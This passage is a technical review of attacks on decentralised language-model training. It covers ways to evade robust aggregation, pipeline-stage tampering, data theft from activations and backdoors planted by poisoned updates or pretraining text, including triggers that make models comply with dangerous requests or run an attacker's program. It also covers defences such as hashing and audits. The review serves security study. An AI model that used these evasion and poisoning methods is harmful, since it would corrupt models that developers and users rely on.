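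Robust averaging does not solve the problem of dishonest peers when peers hold different data. A peer with an unusual update may be lying, or it may hold the run's only Finnish text, and the server cannot tell which. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that this limits every training method. If a fraction δ of peers is dishonest and honest gradients differ by ζ² on average, then for any method there are cases in which the squared gradient stays at or above the order of δζ². More computation does not help, because it does not reveal which peers are honest.

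A dishonest peer can exploit differences between honest peers without sending anything that looks false. In one experiment, five of 25 peers copied a single honest peer, which exaggerated the importance of its data. When honest peers held different digits, accuracy fell to 37% with Krum and 64% with the coordinate-wise median. The plain average still reached 93%, so these defences did more harm than the attack. Averaging the updates in random pairs before applying the rule raised accuracy to 53% with Krum and 79% with the median. Pair averages are more alike than single updates, but one dishonest update corrupts its pair's average, so the share of bad inputs can double.

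*Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Li, Xiao and Skoglund, 2025) describes a method that makes honest updates more alike by giving peers overlapping portions of the data, which requires repeated computation. The impossibility can also be avoided if one set of weights fits every honest peer's data perfectly, because all the honest gradients are zero there and dishonest ones stand out. Large models often come close to this on small datasets, but a language model that trains on a trillion tokens, seeing most of them about once, probably does not.

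In open pretraining, an easier remedy is to have all peers draw random samples from the same public text. The protocol in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) requires this because of the impossibility result. Dishonest peers may ignore the instruction, but the impossibility result concerns only differences among honest peers. The problem would return if decentralised runs began to train on privately held data.

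### Small shifts that add up

Baruch and colleagues showed that attackers can defeat robust rules with updates close to the honest ones, contrary to an assumption in early work on those rules. Honest updates vary from peer to peer, and colluding peers can all send the same slightly shifted value, well inside that natural variation. Some honest updates lie further out, so the shifted value does not stand out and can even become the median. The attackers can estimate the normal variation from their own data, without seeing anyone else's updates. With 20% of the peers corrupt, the attack reduced the accuracy of an image classifier by 50%, and it worked against the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan.

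One such shift does little harm, but the attackers repeat it every round. Suppose honest noise in some direction has size 1 each round and the attackers shift the result by 0.1. Over the 6,190 rounds of Covenant-72B's training, the shifts would add up to 619. The honest noise is random and partly cancels, so its total would typically be about √6,190, or 79.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a rule has this weakness if it ignores which peer sent each update and what that peer sent in earlier rounds. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan are all rules of this kind. For any such rule, there is a simple training problem on which the error never falls below the order of δσ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of honest gradients and μ measures how strongly the loss curves.

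Their remedy is for each peer to send a running average of its gradients, called its momentum:

m = (1 − β) · (current gradient) + β · (previous m)

With β = 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten gradients. Honest noise largely cancels, so honest peers' messages move closer together and leave less room for a persistent shift to hide. Combined with any rule that meets their definition of robustness, momentum makes the remaining error shrink towards zero, provided all honest peers draw on the same data. After T rounds the average squared gradient is of the order of

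√( (σ² / T) · (1/n + δ) )

Adding peers reduces 1/n but not δ. If 10% of peers are dishonest, going from 100 peers to 1,000 lowers the sum in the last bracket from 0.110 to 0.101, so this bound guarantees almost no speedup from the added peers.

The proof also assumes that the same peers are dishonest throughout. If attackers can change identity each round, a peer's history is useless and the impossibility result applies to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification. A permissionless run has no such registration, so an attacker can return with a new account and no record. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) deals with workers that switch between honest and dishonest behaviour, and points out that with a long memory, old misbehaviour continues to affect the average after a peer has turned honest.

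### Errors across billions of weights

Whether a larger model is harder to protect depends on what the error is compared with. Allouah and colleagues compare it with the total spread of honest updates over all weights, and for the rules above their κ does not depend on the model's size. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) uses a stricter standard, the spread in the one direction where honest updates vary most.

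If honest noise has size 1 in every direction, its total size over d weights is √d. For a model with 72.7 billion weights, that is about 270,000, the figure given earlier. An attacker can shift every weight by a fraction of the normal noise, so that no single weight looks unusual, while the combined error grows to the order of √(εd), where ε is the fraction of corrupted updates. This worst case applies to the trimmed mean and to both kinds of median.

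Strong aggregators keep the error on the order of √ε, however many weights the model has. Corrupted updates that pull the average far in one direction must also increase the variance in that direction. These aggregators therefore find the direction of greatest variance, remove the updates that lie far out along it, and repeat. Standard methods for finding this direction take about d³ operations. For Covenant-72B, that would be 3.8 × 10³² operations, or 800 million times the computation of the entire training run.

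Programs avoid this by cutting the updates into small chunks and filtering each chunk separately. Choudhary and colleagues' attack, HiDRA, adds nearly as much error to each chunk as the filter lets through, and the total error across all chunks again grows with √d. With 20% of updates corrupted, accuracy fell in several tests from over 80% to below 10%. Earlier attacks had lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points in the same conditions.

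*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) introduces RandEigen, an algorithm that filters whole updates. It first compresses each update by random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between updates, then looks for the direction of greatest variance in the much smaller space. Its running time grows almost in proportion to the amount of data. On updates with over 8,000 dimensions, RandEigen was more than 300 times faster than earlier strong filters. It countered all ten attacks tested, including HiDRA, and reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack. The proof covers corruption of up to one update in 12, and at that limit the error can be 116 times the spread of the honest updates in the direction where they vary most. In experiments, RandEigen still worked when one update in five was corrupted.

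These results apply only loosely to a run with very few peers. Sixteen honest updates can differ from their average in at most 15 independent directions, however many weights the model has. Their total variance is at most 15 times the variance in the widest direction, so the two standards differ by a factor of at most √15, or about 4, instead of 270,000. The widest direction also takes little computation to find, because a 17-by-17 table of how the updates overlap is enough. But the strong guarantee is also less useful, because the widest direction contains at least a fifteenth of the noise from all 72.7 billion weights, and an error limited to a multiple of that noise can still be very large.

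### Compressed updates and local training

Compression also adds noise. If each peer sends a random one in 64 of its gradient values, scaled up to compensate, the variance from compression is 63 times the squared length of the gradient. Dishonest peers can hide in this noise too, and Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026) note in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* that simply adding such compression to a robust rule is not enough.

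In RoSDHB, a method from Gupta and colleagues, the server picks a random set of weights each round, and all peers send values for that set. The server keeps a separate momentum for each peer and applies the robust rule to these momentums. They prove that this restores a guarantee like the one for uncompressed training. In image-classification tests, RoSDHB resisted attacks better than the leading earlier method.

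The proof is far from practical settings. When peers send one value in 64, it requires a learning rate about 1.5 million times smaller than the 1/L that Allouah and colleagues use for uncompressed training, where L is the upper limit on how sharply the loss can curve. The server would also have to hold about 2.6 trillion numbers in memory for 17 peers and 72.7 billion weights, or about five terabytes at 16 bits each.

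This proof does not cover SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, because each peer chooses which values to send and adds leftovers from earlier rounds, a practice called error feedback. Letting peers choose separately also causes problems for the simplest robust rules, such as the coordinate-wise median. Peers that send no value for a weight count as zeros, so the median is zero if fewer than half of the peers send one. When peers mostly choose different weights, the median would discard nearly the whole update. Gupta and colleagues mention an earlier method that handles error feedback, but its proof needs a restrictive assumption about how gradients vary.

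Another gap concerns the training between exchanges. Molodtsov and colleagues observe that few studies of Byzantine attacks cover several local steps per round, and that many consider only plain gradient descent, not optimisers of the Adam family. Runs based on DiLoCo use both local steps and AdamW. Molodtsov and colleagues extend their method to each, but it requires the trusted data sample.

### Tampered updates and tampered data

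Earlier theory found that training fits the honest data about equally well whether attackers poison data or tamper with updates. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two attacks differ in how they affect performance on new data.

A training method is stable if the trained model's loss changes little when one honest training example changes. A less stable method gives weaker assurance that good results will carry over to unseen examples. If f of n peers are dishonest, poisoned data worsen stability by an amount on the order of f / (n − f). Arbitrary updates worsen it by the square root of that quantity, which is larger, and as the dishonest share approaches half, the damage grows at least as fast as √(f / (n − 2f)). For eight dishonest peers out of 17, the first formula gives 0.9 for poisoned data and the last gives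 2.8 for arbitrary updates, ignoring constant factors.

The difference arises because a data poisoner commits to its data before training starts, while a Byzantine peer can watch the messages and react to even a tiny change in them. The proof of this difference covers only convex losses, which are far simpler than a language model's, and one robust rule, with at least a third of the peers dishonest. It is still a reason to verify that peers computed their updates from a dataset fixed in advance, even if nobody can verify that the data are good.

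### Convergence and backdoors

All the convergence theorems above guarantee that training reaches, or comes close to, a point where the honest peers' average loss is nearly flat. For a neural network this is a modest result, since a flat point need not be a good model. Baruch and colleagues recall an early criticism of Krum, that training could converge to a useless model.

A model can satisfy such a guarantee and still have a backdoor. Honest peers' text almost never contains the trigger, so the model's response to it has almost no effect on their loss. A model with a backdoor could therefore have the same honest loss and equally small gradients as one without, and both would satisfy the theorem. Scoring updates on trusted data can miss a backdoor for the same reason.

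Robust rules limit how fast an attacker can move the weights, but they leave it some influence in every round. Honest peers' gradients counteract changes that raise their loss but provide almost no opposition to changes that barely affect it, so small changes of the second kind can accumulate. Baruch and colleagues planted backdoors in image classifiers this way without reducing ordinary accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues set backdoors aside as a separate, open problem, and Lee and colleagues warn that an attack might succeed while barely biasing any single step.

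## Experiments with tampered updates

Researchers have tested what dishonest participants can do by setting up small shared training runs and controlling one of the participants. The earliest experiments used federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a shared model on data that stays with their owners. An attacker in federated learning is in much the same position as a peer in Covenant-72B, since both train the whole model locally.

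### Backdoors in federated learning

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, attacked two small models. The first was an image classifier with 2.7 million parameters and 100 participants, ten of whom trained in each round. The second was a next-word predictor with 10 million parameters and about 83,000 participants, each representing one Reddit user. In each round, 100 of these participants trained. The attacker wanted the classifier to label cars with an unusual feature, such as racing stripes, as birds, and the word predictor to finish a particular sentence with a chosen word.

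One dishonest participant could plant a backdoor, in the form of a hidden task, in a single round. It trained its copy of the model on the normal and hidden tasks together, then enlarged its update so that the change would survive averaging. Accuracy on the hidden task jumped to almost 100% and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the normal task stayed the same. A participant that trained on bad data without enlarging its update could not plant the backdoor in one round. When attackers took part repeatedly in the image task, those using the first method did as well with 1% of the participants as data poisoners did with 20%.

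Capping the size of each update weakens this attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a cap combined with random noise, using 1,000 participants per round. Some backdoors still worked when the attacker controlled 5% of the participants, and settings strict enough to stop them also badly reduced the model's accuracy on its normal task. Krum, which selects a single update, made the attack easier. An attacker with a tiny share of the participants could usually get its own update selected, and the server then used that update alone.

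Each peer in Covenant-72B supplied about 6% of the average, slightly more than the 5% in that test. But a bad update is harder to detect among updates from phone users, whose data vary more than public text shared by all peers. Federated learning also often hides individual updates from the server to protect privacy, whereas Covenant's validator could inspect every submission.

Later research has often kept to similar tasks. *BackFed* (2025), a set of standard tests for federated backdoors, uses image classifiers, tweets and almost the same trigger sentence about pasta as the 2018 experiments. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes backdoors in models with eight billion parameters, but the dishonest party is the server that combines the updates. These backdoors were noticeably harder to plant when fine-tuning could change only about 5% as many parameters as the full model has. The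 experiment is relevant to runs such as Pluralis-8B, where one company owns all the machines that do the averaging.

### One bad stage in a pipeline

Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, were the first to show that an attacker who controls a single stage can spoil pipeline training. They fine-tuned existing language models split across six machines. In some training steps, an attacker took over a middle stage and either reversed the signs of the activations or sent random noise in place of gradients. The attacker never controlled the first or last stage, which Pluralis tried to ensure in its own run by operating those stages itself. The table gives the final perplexity of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 (lower is better).

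| Fine-tuning text | No attack | Activations altered in 30% of steps | Activations altered in 70% of steps | Gradients altered in 30% of steps | Gradients altered in 70% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 40 | 56 | 2,504 | 25 | 788 |
| arXiv abstracts | 35 | 29 | 843 | 23 | 275 |
| Web pages | 53 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

Tampering with 70% of the steps raised perplexity in every test, by factors of 1.8 to 87 across this model and a smaller one with 350 million parameters. The results at 30% were erratic, and in seven of the 12 comparisons the attacked model did better than the unattacked one. Lu and colleagues suspect that the unattacked models had overfitted, learning their small training sets so closely that they predicted new text worse. Overfitted models are a poor baseline, so the experiment provides little evidence about occasional tampering.

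The robust averaging rules offer no direct protection here because a stage receives activations from only one predecessor, so it has no other values to include in a median. Even in Agora, where several peers hold copies of each stage, a given piece of text normally passes through only one copy of each stage.

### A backdoor from one stage

Ersoy and colleagues gave an attacker the same position but a stealthier aim. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta, on questions and answers about finance. They divided its 16 layers into four equal stages and let the attacker control only the second. The attacker could not read the text or change the other 12 layers. Its goal was to make the model comply with dangerous requests, such as a request for malware instructions, whenever the prompt contained a trigger word.

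Before the shared fine-tuning, the attacker used a private copy of the same public model to find a change to its own four layers that produced the hidden behaviour. It then added that change to its stage gradually during the fine-tuning.

With the trigger present, 6% of the attacked model's answers were safe, compared with 80% for a model that went through the same fine-tuning without an attack. A separate safety model classified the answers. The loss on held-out finance questions barely changed.

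Ersoy and colleagues then gave the finished model further safety training, using examples of good responses to dangerous requests. The backdoor still worked in about 60% of cases. When the attacker had instead added the whole change at the start of fine-tuning, the safety training removed the backdoor. Ersoy and colleagues attribute the backdoor's survival to the gradual method. But the attacker also finished the gradual change later, so less honest fine-tuning followed that could weaken it, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

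The result comes from one small model, one dataset and 750 steps of fine-tuning. The safety training used a learning rate a tenth of that used in the fine-tuning, so stronger safety training might have removed more of the backdoor. The attacker also needed to know the starting model and which layers it would receive. A participant in an open run could easily find out the starting model, and could prepare for every possible set of layers if it did not know which it would receive.

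A more important limit is that nobody else held a copy of the attacker's stage. In Pluralis-8B, a dozen or more machines typically shared each middle stage and regularly averaged parts of their weights, which would dilute a change that only one of them had made. An attacker would have to make a larger change, repeat it for longer or control several machines in the same stage. Nobody has measured how well any of these would work.

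Participants can also plant unwanted behaviour without sending any weights or activations. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied a form of reinforcement learning in which participants exchange written answers to maths or programming problems. A program rewards answers with the right format and final result, and every participant trains its model to write more like the rewarded answers. In the experiment, one of four participants added extra material to its correct answers. Because the reward applied to the whole answer, the other three participants' models, with 1.5 billion parameters each, learned the extra material along with the solution.

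Within about 40 rounds, almost all the honest models' answers contained a phrase the attacker had inserted. In a separate test, about 90% of the relevant answers included the false sum 2 + 2 = 5. In programming tasks, over half the solutions loaded a code library that an attacker might own. A reader could notice the odd phrase, but the reward program checked only the format and the result. The attack failed at very low levels of malicious participation when all participants answered the same problems, but remained effective when the attacker could choose its own problems and supply every answer to them.

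### Why sabotage is easier to notice than a backdoor

The largest increase in perplexity in the table above, from 40 to 2,504, is a rise in loss from 3.7 to 7.8, since loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Engineers comparing training methods pay attention to differences of 0.01, so they would almost certainly notice damage on this scale. They could then return to an earlier checkpoint even before identifying the machine responsible.

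A backdoor's effect on the average loss is far smaller. Suppose that its trigger turns up by accident once in ten million tokens of test text and adds 10 to the loss on the next token. The average loss then rises by

10 / 10,000,000 = 0.000001

which is far too small to notice.

The contrast is less sharp when the sabotage is mild. A saboteur who only wants to slow a run down could keep the loss slightly above what the organisers expected, and the organisers might blame the data or the optimiser. A careless backdoor attacker may also damage ordinary performance and so reveal the attack. The attacker in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment avoided this partly by changing its layers in small steps. Larger or more frequent changes worked less well overall.

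Most research on attacks against pipelines has been about sabotage. The tests by Dolatabadi and colleagues, for example, focus on corrupted signals that disrupt training. A defence that succeeds in such tests may still fail against an attacker who wants training to succeed.

### Reading other contributors' data

A stage can also do harm without altering anything it sends. In *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025) had the third of six stages compute its outputs correctly but record the activations it received. The attacker used public text to train a second model to turn activations back into words. This worked because fine-tuning barely changes a model's early layers, so the public version of the model produced almost the same activations as the private one and the attacker could train on those instead.

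The team tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and recovered most of the words in the fine-tuning text. They also used invented personal records, and counted a detail as stolen only if every letter and digit was right. The attacker recovered 62% of email addresses and 42% of phone numbers from Bloom-7B1, compared with 42% and 16% from Llama 3 8B. It recovered at least 95% of birthdays from all three models. Because the stage sends only correct values, the theft doesn't damage the trained model, and neither the loss nor a check of the stage's messages would reveal it.

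The attack mostly failed when the attacker's second model had a different architecture from the target model. It would also be harder during pretraining, because the attacker would have no public version of the model to practise on and the early layers would keep changing. The attack therefore mainly endangers people who fine-tune a model on private records using strangers' machines.

### Whether pretraining would erase a backdoor

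No published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor in a large language model by tampering with updates during pretraining. The evidence on tampered updates comes from fine-tuning fairly small language models and from older, even smaller networks. Researchers have planted backdoors by poisoning the pretraining text, as in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues, 2026). A peer in a data-parallel run could train on poisoned text and send the resulting update, so the lack of an experiment is weak evidence that the attack would fail.

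The closest test is still from 2018, when Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked their word predictor, a language model about 7,000 times smaller than Covenant-72B, at different points in 10,000 rounds of training. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon disappeared, but those planted after the first 1,000 rounds, when the model was converging, tended to last. Their explanation is that honest participants at first learn the same common patterns, so their combined updates are large and overwrite the backdoor, while later updates reflect the peculiarities of each participant's data and mostly cancel out.

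A long pretraining run would give honest peers many more chances to overwrite an early change. Pluralis-8B's pretraining took 60,000 steps, compared with 750 in Ersoy and colleagues' fine-tuning. Their method also requires a finished model to prepare the change, and there isn't one when pretraining begins. They attacked the model's refusal of dangerous requests, which developers normally teach after pretraining, so an attacker would have to plant something else that could survive the later stages. Backdoors planted through data, at least, can survive them. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier work in which harmful behaviour from poisoned pretraining text persisted through later fine-tuning.

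Other factors favour the attacker, especially if honest text rarely contains the trigger. In the 2018 word predictor, participants updated a word's own weights only if the word occurred in their data, and backdoors with common trigger sentences faded sooner than those with rare ones. An attacker can also stay in the training run and renew the backdoor whenever it weakens.

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, studied how backdoors are planted and forgotten during training. They trained an image classifier with 100 simulated trainers, with a single trainer making each update. When half the trainers were dishonest, the backdoor worked on 99.5% of images with the trigger. Checking a random tenth of the steps and giving trainers caught cheating fewer turns cut this to 7.2%.

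They also derived formulas for how often a backdoor is active in the long run. In their classifier, two dishonest steps in a row were enough to plant it, and it stayed active through 27 honest steps. It therefore disappeared only after 28 honest steps in a row. If p is the share of dishonest steps and q = 1 − p, the backdoor stays active for an average of

A = (1 − q²⁸) / (p · q²⁸)

steps each time. The attacker then needs an average of R steps to restore it, so the backdoor is active for a share A / (A + R) of the time. R is 1/p if honest steps leave a half-planted backdoor intact, and 1/p² if a single honest step wipes it out. These two cases give the following range:

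| Dishonest share of steps | Time active if honest steps wipe out partial progress | Time active if partial progress lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 25% |
| 5% | 14% | 76% |
| 10% | 64% | 95% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The numbers would differ for a language model, and runs such as Covenant-72B average honest and dishonest updates in every round. But forgetting probably gives limited protection in those runs too if a moderately large attacker never leaves.

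Seddik and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know when training will end, because otherwise it could wait and poison only the final steps. Open runs often make the end easy to predict. Covenant AI had a public token target, and for the last 90 rounds it gave peers a visibly different mixture of text. A backdoor planted once near the beginning of such a run would probably fade, but one planted in those last rounds would be followed by very little honest training. Organisers could reduce this risk by admitting only trusted peers to the final phase, which in Covenant-72B was about 1.5% of the rounds. They would still need to check that the phase was long enough to remove a backdoor planted just before it.

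## Experiments with poisoned training data

If a peer trains correctly on poisoned text, an auditor who repeats the calculation on the same text will get the same update. The auditor can catch this kind of cheating by recomputation only if someone other than the peer chose the text in advance, because the auditor can then train on the assigned text and compare the results.

The milder limit that Boudou and colleagues proved for poisoned data assumes a dataset fixed before training. It does not cover a peer that picks its own text, because that peer can study the current model and write new poison every round.

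### How many documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of a model's training data. Researchers used to measure poison as such a share, which made large models look safer because the same share of a larger dataset means more documents for the attacker to plant. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

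The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

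The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates visibly broken text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this did not appear to protect it.

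The team then resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. In fine-tuning, too, the number mattered much more than the share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

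The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and other backdoors have needed very different amounts. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool use in a model with four billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those made up almost half the data, and success was common only with about 1,000 or more. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 23 examples were enough for a reliable backdoor in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 or fewer were enough in one with seven billion.

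A model's susceptibility can also depend on what the backdoor does. *ToxScreen* (2026) covers models with one to 70 billion parameters. Among them, Llama 3.1 8B largely resisted a backdoor that caused misclassification but was the most susceptible to one that disabled refusals. The experiments support the idea that an attacker need not do more work to poison a larger dataset, but they don't establish an amount of poisoned data that works for every model and purpose.

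### What survives post-training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had studied this earlier in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 0.6 to seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models on clean data to be helpful and safe. Three of the four planted behaviours survived, but safety training overwrote the fourth, compliance with dangerous requests. The models may have been too weak to learn this behaviour properly, since they often produced incoherent text when the trigger appeared.

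In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, researchers from Anthropic and its fellows programme turned poisoned models into agents that run commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The most effective trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally on the target's machines, so the attacker would not have to insert a trigger later. The backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training, and tests without the trigger did not reveal it.

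*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) planted a simpler bias, a preference for one company over its rival, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The table compares the three studies at a poison share of 0.1%.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Survived, in up to 100% of responses |
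| Zhang and colleagues | Repeating a private prompt after a trigger | Survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | Favouring a product or a false fact, with no trigger | Survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | Complying with dangerous requests after a trigger | No measurable effect |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Running the attacker's program | 92.7% of prompts at 4 billion parameters, counting any success in 32 tries |
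| Graf and colleagues | Favouring one company, with no trigger | Preference up 2.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 19.0 before fine-tuning |

The two 2026 studies found different effects of model size. The agents' backdoor was stronger in larger models, working on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at four billion. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, fine-tuning removed more of the bias from larger models. The studies also differed in the behaviours, the post-training and the style of the poison. The agents' backdoor was strong when the poisoned documents stated the behaviour as a fact in ordinary prose, but when the documents imitated conversations, its success rate at four billion parameters fell to 3.2%. Graf and colleagues used questions and answers, which might explain part of the difference.

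Smaller amounts of poisoned data have less effect after post-training. One agent trained on 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues, ran the attacker's program on 1.4% of prompts. This was a single run with a harder trigger, a rare string inserted into an unrelated task. Backdoors that make a model output gibberish are more durable. Zhang and colleagues still found this behavior after post-training when only one million of the 100 billion training tokens were poisoned. An amount of poisoned data that can plant a backdoor during pretraining may therefore be too small to leave one that is useful to an attacker after post-training.

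### What one peer could add to Covenant-72B

A single peer in the Covenant-72B run handled far more text than these attacks needed. With 192 sequences per batch, 2,048 tokens per sequence and 30 local steps, it processed

192 × 2,048 × 30 ≈ 11.8 million tokens

in every round. The 420,000 poisoned tokens from the 2025 experiments would fill less than 4% of that. A peer that stayed for all 6,190 rounds could deliver 250 poisoned documents by training on one every 25 rounds, hidden among 144,000 sequences. It could also reach the 0.1% share used in the persistence studies. One peer supplied about 6% of the run's training text, so it would need to poison less than 2% of its own.

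By these figures, an attacker would have had room for the poisoned data, but the attack might not have worked. None of the studies tested poisoned data that enters a pretraining run through one of many peers. Covenant-72B is also more than five times the size of the largest model in the 2025 experiments and was trained on about four times as much text.

Averaging probably gives less protection than it seems to. A poisoned sequence makes up 1/192 of its peer's batch, and the peer has a weight of about 1/17 in the average, so the sequence's overall weight is roughly 1/3,264, the same as in a centralised run with batches of 3,264 sequences. This comparison is approximate because AdamW rescales each peer's changes before the average. It is also unclear whether 30 poisoned local steps teach the model as much as 30 shared updates. If they don't, an attacker would do better to spread its documents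 over many rounds.

Compression could be a bigger obstacle. Peers sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values and kept the rest in a buffer that shrank by 5% per round. Suppose that poison pushes a weight by the same small amount δ every round. The unsent total then approaches

δ + 0.95δ + 0.95²δ + … = δ / (1 − 0.95) = 20δ

If 20δ is too small to be among the 64 largest values, the poison alone never causes that change to be sent. But clean text may also change the same weight, making the total large enough to send, and an attacker can raise δ by using more poison. A single round's contribution to the buffer halves after about 14 rounds.

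Later training on clean data would also weaken the backdoor, unless the peer kept renewing it. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

A peer could also use bad text simply to make the model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a poisoned share ε raises perplexity on clean text, and found that the relative increase is roughly

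Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

If the loss were smooth around its minimum, the exponent a would be 2, and a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number. Both C and a rose with model size, so a high share of poison does more damage to larger models, though a tiny share does not necessarily do so. One peer in Covenant-72B could have poisoned at most about 6% of the text, and serious damage would probably have shown up in the loss.

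### Controlling which text peers use

The obvious countermeasure is for the organisers to choose the text that peers train on. According to Lidin and colleagues, Covenant-72B's organisers converted the whole corpus into tokens beforehand, divided it into files called shards and put them online. They assigned each peer a portion, which could overlap with other peers' portions, but this does not stop a peer from adding other text.

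Gauntlet, the run's scoring system, includes a test of whether peers use their assignments. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, explain its first version. The validator applies a peer's update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on some of the assigned text and on some randomly chosen text. It records +1 if the fall is larger on the assigned text and −1 if it is smaller, and keeps a running average:

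new μ = γ · (old μ) + (1 − γ) · (+1 or −1)

Here γ sets how slowly old results lose weight. A model usually improves most on text it has just trained on, so μ should rise above zero for a peer that trains on its assigned text and stay near zero for one that ignores it. The test was meant to catch peers that copy someone else's update or submit the same update under several accounts.

The test can detect missing assigned text but is poorly suited to finding extra text. A peer that replaces 250 of its 5,760 sequences with poison still trains on the other 5,510 and should still improve most on its assigned text. In an earlier run with 1.2 billion parameters, the organisers welcomed additional data. Peers could adapt the training script, and the reward system encouraged them to process more than the standard 400,000 tokens per round. Afterwards, the organisers could only estimate that the model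 had trained on 100 to 200 billion tokens. The 2025 paper acknowledges that malicious behaviour could escape the scoring system.

Published data hashes make the assignment precise. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file changes. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which concerns audio data, describes protecting a whole dataset by hashing every sample, then hashing those hashes together in a tree until a single root hash remains. The organisers publish the root hash before training, and the training program stops if its data do not match. For Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 537 million sequences, around 30 hashes would be enough to prove that a given sequence belonged to the corpus.

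Checking a shard's hash protects honest peers if someone tampers with the storage or the downloads. But a dishonest peer can download the right shard, confirm its hash and then train on something else. An auditor has to repeat some of the training on the published text to detect this. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), retraining selected segments revealed even small amounts of undeclared data. A Covenant auditor would also need the peer's private error buffer and a rule against the extra data that the earlier run had encouraged.

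*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident record of training that lets an outsider check whether a particular sample was used or left out. The proposal assumes a trainer that certifies its own model, so in a volunteer run every peer would have to produce such a record for its own updates. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that one protocol for proving which data a model used fails when the data are not fully known beforehand, as in reinforcement learning.

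### Poison already in the public corpus

Hashes and recomputation can show that a peer used the official text, but that text may itself be poisoned. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) states this limit for hash trees, which can show that training used the supplied data but not that the data were clean. If the shared corpus is poisoned, honest peers will pass every audit while sending correct updates that train a backdoor into the model.

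Robust averaging would not protect against poisoned data, because the harmful updates come from honest peers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* cites a 2026 federated-learning study in which attackers spread poisoned examples across honest participants' data. With less than 10% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked over 85% of the time, and defences designed to find malicious participants did not detect the attack.

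Attackers can poison training data collected from the web in several ways. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that someone could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia by making edits just before the site's regular snapshots. This would poison about 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy expired domains on those lists and change what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) estimates that poisoning 0.01% of one large image dataset this way would cost about $60.

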